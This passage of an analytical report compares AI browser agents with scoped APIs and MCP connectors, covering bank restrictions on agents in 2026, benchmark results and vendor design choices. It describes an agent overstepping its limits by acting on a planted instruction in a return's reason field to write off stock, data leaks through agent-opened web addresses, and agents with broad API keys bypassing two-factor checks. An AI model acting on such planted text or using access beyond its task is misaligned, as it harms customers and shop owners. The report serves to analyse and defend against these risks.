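The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). Its contents weren't public then. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Such fees could particularly affect agents, since an agent that checks a balance before every purchase makes more requests than an app that updates once a night. Experts interviewed in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expected either the banks or the apps to sue, depending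 on the fees. Whether the CFPB has since published the proposal is unconfirmed.

| | Europe | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First legal step | Proposal in July 2013 | Law passed in July 2010 |
| Technical rules | Applied from September 2019 | Finished in October 2024, then suspended |
| Fees for basic access | Generally none | Barred in 2024, now under reconsideration |
| Who drove the change | Lawmakers | Mostly banks and data companies, through contracts |

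Europe took about six years to get from the proposal to working rules. In the United States, more than 16 years after Congress acted, access still depends largely on private agreements, and a bank can change the terms when an agreement expires.

### The banks and AI agents in October 2026

The argument over passwords returned in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta released its Muse assistant. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes what four large financial companies did within about a week:

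- **JPMorgan Chase** said it would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. From January 2027, its terms will treat anything an agent does with a customer's access as authorized by the customer.
- **Citigroup** said it doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts.
- **Charles Schwab** said it blocks unauthorized agents that try to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week.
- **Wells Fargo** didn't block agents, but wrote new terms that put the risk on the customer.

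JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share data through read-only connections. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), an agent can read a JPMorgan balance through a company such as Plaid but can't send money or pay a bill.

The banks cite security, which is a fair concern because a misled agent can do harm with a customer's login. But they also have money at stake. A read-only interface blocks transfers that would benefit the customer as well as fraudulent ones. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, warned that agents could move savings out of checking accounts paying about 0.1 per cent into alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. A customer with $10,000 would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

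Blocking also has limits. FDX (2026) reported at its July webinar that some banks were seeing agents built from open-source tools scrape their pages, and found these agents harder to tell from real people.

### A fixed script and an agent that chooses

A warehouse robot and a browser agent may both have far more authority than they need, but the excess is much more dangerous with the agent. Suppose the stock program has 40 functions and the robot's account can use all of them, but its script uses only "New receipt". The chance that the robot will use any of the other 39 against its owner's wishes is close to zero, because the script never calls them.

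Suppose a customer writes in the "reason" field of a return that the warehouse should write off every pair of that model. The scripted robot types the sentence into "Notes" without interpreting it and moves on to the next row. An agent doing the same job interprets the sentence and may look for the write-off page. If the account can write off stock, the request will succeed.

GSA could therefore argue that its robots delete data only if someone has programmed them to. No vendor could truthfully say the same of a browser agent. In FDX's (2026) summary of its webinar, panelists similarly said that AI breaks the "deterministic assumptions" behind older API security.

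Scripted robots with broad access also carry risks. Someone who steals the robot's password, or a developer who edits its script, can use all 40 functions. A script may click the wrong button after an update changes the layout, and it can repeat an error thousands of times before anybody notices. Narrow roles are worth having for scripted robots too, but a company that neglected them could still predict what its robots would do on an ordinary day.

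### Which controls carry over

Separate accounts are the robot control that helps most with browser agents. An agent with its own user in the stock program, limited to recording returns, couldn't write anything off, whatever it read. Removing access promptly matters as much for an agent as for a robot. A vault helps less, because it protects the password but not the session the agent works in after login.

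Logs are useful for AI agents too, as they were for earlier software robots. But an agent has no script that explains its steps, so the company also needs the agent's task history, as in the bookkeeper's case.

Consumers rarely have any of this, because shops don't let them add users with limited roles. Gmail comes closer, since a delegate has a separate login. But a delegate can read, send and delete mail, so an agent added as a delegate would have its own identity but not much less authority.

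A consumer also has no staff to look after the agent, so they would have to set up its access, read its logs every week and remove its access when the job is over. GSA paid people to do this work for 119 robots, and much of it still didn't get done.

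## Why did vendors build on human interfaces instead of waiting for scoped APIs?

Employers used scripted software robots mainly where an application had no usable API. AI vendors gave a similar reason for building agents that click through web pages, saying that the pages already existed and one model could learn to use all of them. This reason is fairly convincing, but it doesn't explain why vendors later put agents into browsers where users were already logged in to their accounts. Convenience and competition probably mattered more in that decision.

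### What the vendors said

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a public beta of "computer use", which let its Claude model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) says the company was teaching Claude general computer skills "instead of making specific tools" for individual tasks. Its *Developing a computer use model* explains that developers used to build tools to fit the model, but could now "make the model fit the tools". Anthropic had trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others.

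OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used its own web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the agent could act on the web "without requiring custom API integrations". OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), about the model behind Operator, calls the screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface" that could reach the "long tail" of digital tasks.

In December 2025, Google gave the reason that some tasks involve more than one site. Parker, of Chrome's security team, wrote that an agent might have to collect ingredients on one site and fill a shopping cart on another.

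Vendors have said much less about the other likely reasons:

| Reason | Who gives it |
| --- | --- |
| One skill works on every site | Anthropic and OpenAI, at launch |
| Many tasks have no suitable API | OpenAI, at launch |
| Tasks cross several sites | Google, in 2025 |
| Existing logins save setup | OpenAI in part, for its later Chrome extension |
| An API's owner can refuse or charge | Inference from how platforms behave |
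| Rivals were releasing agents | Inference from the dates |

Anthropic also said it released the feature early to deal with safety problems while its models were still too weak to need its stricter safeguards. This is a reason to release an agent early, but not to give it any particular kind of access.

### How much can an API do?

The share of all websites that offer a public API for the things people do on their pages is unconfirmed. The nearest estimate comes from *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which used WebArena, a benchmark containing working copies of several kinds of site. A program scores each task by checking the agent's answer, the page it reached or the change it made, such as putting the right item in a cart.

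The researchers examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that an agent restricted to APIs couldn't have completed 50 of them, however capable it was. With a sample of that size, the share for the whole benchmark is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. Coverage varied a lot between sites:

| Site | API functions | Quality | Example of a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitLab, for storing code | 988 | Good | Finding a user's official username from a displayed name |
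| Map | 53 | Good | None given |
| Shop and its administration pages | 556 | Fair | Adding items to a wish list |
| Forum modelled on Reddit | 31 | Poor | Searching posts |

The forum originally had only 18 functions, and the researchers wrote the other 13 themselves. An outside vendor couldn't do that for a real site.

The gap is probably larger on ordinary consumer sites than in WebArena, which uses open-source software that outsiders can inspect and extend. A typical shop doesn't give customers a token for its API, and Song and colleagues mention that Amazon has no API for shopping.

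Business software has better API coverage, but it still has gaps. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on three business systems, including ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 10 required an administrator to act as another user. The agent that called the API found what looked like the right function and received a success message, but nothing changed because the feature depended on cookies in the browser session. An agent using the web page switched users in two clicks.

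The researchers found no reliable API route for building a workflow in a drag-and-drop editor, but that was the only such action, and none of their test tasks needed it. Vendors that waited for APIs would therefore have ruled out relatively little office work on these systems, but probably most online shopping.

### One skill for every site

Early agents could attempt tasks on almost any site, but they did better on some than on others. On OSWorld, a test of general computer use, Anthropic's 2024 model completed 14.9 per cent of tasks, or 22 per cent when allowed more steps. OpenAI's model reached 38.1 per cent three months later, compared with 72.4 per cent for people.

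OpenAI also published small trials on individual sites. Its agent created a shopping list in the app Todoist in 10 of 10 attempts, but found a suitable house on the property site Redfin in 3 of 10. On a site for hiring venues, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the user gave exact times and suggested checking the filters, and in 3 of 10 when the request was vaguer.

Agents no longer need a human interface to use one general skill across different systems. Bechard and colleagues gave an agent a terminal where it could write and run commands, and let it work out how to call the APIs of three systems. The same design worked on all three without a custom tool for each action. However, such an agent can only do what the API supports, so the argument that human interfaces are more general depends heavily on how much the APIs cover.

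### Three comparisons of the two routes

Vendors might have chosen web pages because agents performed better on them, but the comparisons give little support to that explanation.

Song and colleagues tested three agents in 2024, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. One browsed, one called APIs, and one could do both. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed:

| Site | Browsing | API | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
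| GitLab | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shop administration | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Forum | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| Tasks across several sites | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| All tasks | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

In one task, two agents had to count one programmer's changes to a project. The API agent could do it in three lines of code. The browsing agent scrolled through other people's changes until it ran out of steps, then answered zero.

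The API agent led partly because the browsing agent it was compared with was weak. The best of the other agents at the time scored 36.5 per cent on the same benchmark, though its instructions were written with WebArena's tasks in mind. In January 2025, OpenAI's agent reached 58.1 per cent using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. It used a different model, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the result suggests that better models could close much of the gap.

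*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared four ways for agents to use the same simulated shops, on 91 tasks that included finding products, comparing prices and checking out. One agent browsed the pages. Another used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a service offers an agent a list of tools. A third used NLWeb, in which a site answers ordinary-language questions with structured data. The last searched a stored copy of all the shops' pages and used special functions to buy things.

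| Route | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 57% | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Stored copy | 68% | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

These are averages over four models. The browsing agent was slow because it took 23 steps per task on average and had to process a new page after most of them. Some of its lower success rate may be due to search, because it used each shop's ordinary text search while the other agents had a search that matched products by meaning. With GPT-4.1, the browsing agent completed all the cart and checkout tasks, where search matters less, and the MCP agent completed 73 per cent of them.

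Bechard and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, using 729 tasks and four models. They tested a browsing agent, a terminal agent, and an agent that chose from a ready-made list of MCP tools.

| Model | Browsing | API through a terminal | MCP tool list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
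| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

Browsing was about as accurate as the terminal for three of the four models, but it cost two to eight times as much. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the systems and has an interest in how companies automate it. Still, they adapted most of the tasks from benchmarks designed for browsing agents, so the choice of tasks probably didn't favour the API.

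The MCP agent failed mainly because its tools didn't cover the tasks. When asked to order an iPad, it found the right item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket. Giving the agent one general tool that could send any API request closed most of the gap.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a useful agent with narrow authority. The general tool helped because it allowed more, and only the credential behind such a tool limits what an agent can do with it. A short list of tools can work well if someone writes it for the task, such as one that lets an agent read one order and submit one return. But the researchers used existing open-source lists unchanged, which is closer to what most users would find.

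Vendors accepted higher costs and slower agents in return for reaching more sites. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of the cost. The full code of a page can exceed a million tokens, the small pieces of text that vendors charge for. At $2 per million tokens, reading a page of that size at each of 20 steps would cost about $40. Real agents avoid most of this cost by using screenshots or a simplified version of the page.

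### An API needs its owner's agreement

Even where an API exists, its owner decides who may use it. Lù and colleagues point out that developers control their APIs closely and may refuse requests from heavy users. An owner can also charge for access or withdraw it, as banks and data companies have found.

A shop may have commercial reasons to refuse to offer an API, since an agent that orders through one bypasses the shop's paid promotions. In its brief for Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation says companies have tried to limit AI tools that may not serve their business interests. It argues that hacking law shouldn't give these companies "veto power" over how the public uses information on their websites.

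Vendors have an obvious reason to prefer customer logins to APIs, though none of the launch posts mentions it. An agent with a customer's login doesn't have to wait for the site owner to issue an API credential. It can do nearly everything the customer can until the owner detects and blocks it.

The advantage is also temporary if the site objects, as Amazon's blocks show. Besides acting without permission, OpenAI named DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Uber and other companies as collaborators when it launched Operator, and suggested that agents could help businesses turn more visits into sales.

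### Existing logins and rival products

The first agents started without the user's everyday logins. Operator used a remote browser and asked the user to take over when a site needed a password or payment details. Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers who tried Anthropic's 2024 agent had to supply the computer themselves. Anthropic advised them to begin with low-risk tasks.

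Saving the user from logging in therefore can't explain the original decision to build on human interfaces. It better explains later products such as Comet, Claude in Chrome and the Codex extension, which work in sessions the user already has. Someone with ten accounts can start using such an agent immediately, whereas a new browser needs ten logins and a set of connectors needs ten approvals. OpenAI's advice on when to use the Codex extension supports this explanation, but Perplexity's reasons for this design are unconfirmed.

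Competition probably also pushed vendors to build on human interfaces. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) lists agent releases by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in late 2024, shortly before Operator. By 2026, according to the newsletter aicentral, Claude in Chrome had more than seven million downloads and Samsung was shipping its Galaxy S26 phone with Comet installed. The newsletter argues that a place in the user's session is "too commercially valuable a position to cede to competitors".

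That is a commentator's view, and the dates alone can't prove it, since several companies may have released agents at about the same time only because models had become good enough. But a vendor that made users log in again for every site would have been at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

### The case for starting with less access

Critics can reasonably say that vendors knew the risks and had safer ways to begin. When Anthropic launched computer use, it warned about prompt injection and reported that Claude had accidentally stopped a long screen recording during a demonstration, losing all the footage. OpenAI trained its first agent to decline banking transactions and to ask before placing an order. In an early internal test, the agent recognized all but one of the planted instructions.

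Vendors could have limited access in at least three ways:

- **Connectors** could have handled email and calendars, which already had APIs with scopes.
- **A separate browser** could have held only the logins that a task needed, as Operator's did.
- **Read-only access** could have let an agent compare prices or find an order without changing anything.

Google designed something close to the last option for Chrome. Parker describes one set of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. A separate check, which isn't exposed to untrusted page content, determines whether an origin is relevant to the task. But Google's first release tracked only the second set, because the company wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks.

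The risks also fall largely on people who didn't choose the design. Users may lose money or private data, and sites have to handle the disputes that follow. Lù and colleagues add that agents increase the load on websites and that sites respond with harder CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software), which also shut out some legitimate users.

Each alternative would have made the agent less useful. Connectors wouldn't have reached a small shop without an API, and a read-only agent couldn't have returned a pair of shoes. Even a read-only agent can leak what it has read by opening a web address that contains the information. For that reason, when the model writes an address itself, Chrome opens it only if the address is known and public.

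The vendors' best reply is that sites had little reason to build interfaces for agents before anyone used agents. Lù and colleagues, who want such interfaces, acknowledge that adding suitable actions to existing APIs would take substantial work and benefit only agents that call APIs. Banks also moved towards APIs only after budgeting apps had spent years logging in with customers' passwords, so AI vendors might have had to wait a very long time for scoped APIs.

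This is a good reason for agents to use web pages, but a much weaker reason for them to use every login the user has. An agent in a separate browser can use the same pages with only the shop's login, which only requires signing in once more.

### Both routes in 2026

Vendors never chose one route exclusively. According to Bechard and colleagues, Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, a month after computer use. An MCP connector for the shoe shop could receive a message like this:

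```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "submit_return",
    "arguments": { "order": "5512", "item": "shoes" }
  }
}
```

The connector would then call the shop's API with its own credential, which could be a narrow OAuth token like the one described earlier.

MCP works across competing vendors' products. Bechard and colleagues used OpenAI's agent-building software with MCP servers for all three business systems. But the protocol defines how an agent and a tool communicate, and it doesn't limit how much the tool can do. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes MCP servers from Microsoft and the Chrome DevTools project that control a whole browser. If that browser is logged in to the shop, the agent has the same broad session as before.

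An MCP connection can even add authority. According to aicentral, researchers revealed in November 2025 that Comet's local MCP interface gave access to the user's computer without explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface after the researchers published their findings. Lù and colleagues also warn that an agent with a powerful API key can get around password prompts and two-factor checks that would stop it on the website.

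WebMCP tools, still on trial in Chrome, work in the page the user has open, so a return form submitted this way still carries the user's session cookie. WebMCP makes the agent's job easier without narrowing the login, and the agent can still click anything else on the page. (An unrelated scheme, *webMCP* (2025), adds structured descriptions to web pages. In its creators' own tests it reduced the text a model had to read by 67.6 per cent on average.)

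The shopping protocols limit payments more directly. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in September 2025, lets an agent pay with a token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released the same month, uses signed records of what the user has agreed to buy. Both resemble the European rule that ties an approval to an amount and a payee. But neither restricts what an agent can do if it is also logged in to the shop with a saved card.

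| Route | What limits the agent | Could it buy a second pair during a return? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser logged in to the shop | The shop's rules for that customer | Yes |
| MCP connector with a returns-only token | The token's scopes and the list of tools | No |
| MCP server controlling a logged-in browser | The shop's rules for that customer | Yes |
| WebMCP tool on the shop's page | The shop's rules for that customer | Yes, through the rest of the page |
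| Payment token for one purchase | The seller, amount and time limit | Not with that token, if the user approved no purchase |

The number of consumer sites that offered an official MCP connector in October 2026 is unconfirmed, as is the number of shops that accepted either payment protocol.

Vendors are also still improving agents' ability to use human interfaces. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announces that computer use has left beta and introduces a tool that helps agents find the right element on a web page. Its example is an agent that reads a document and files a claim through an insurer's web portal.

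Lù and colleagues propose an interface built specifically for agents. A site could let an agent do more than its current API allows but less than a person can do on the page. It could put agents' requests in a queue so they don't slow the site for human visitors. The researchers chose not to build a prototype because they think websites, users and AI developers should design the interface together.
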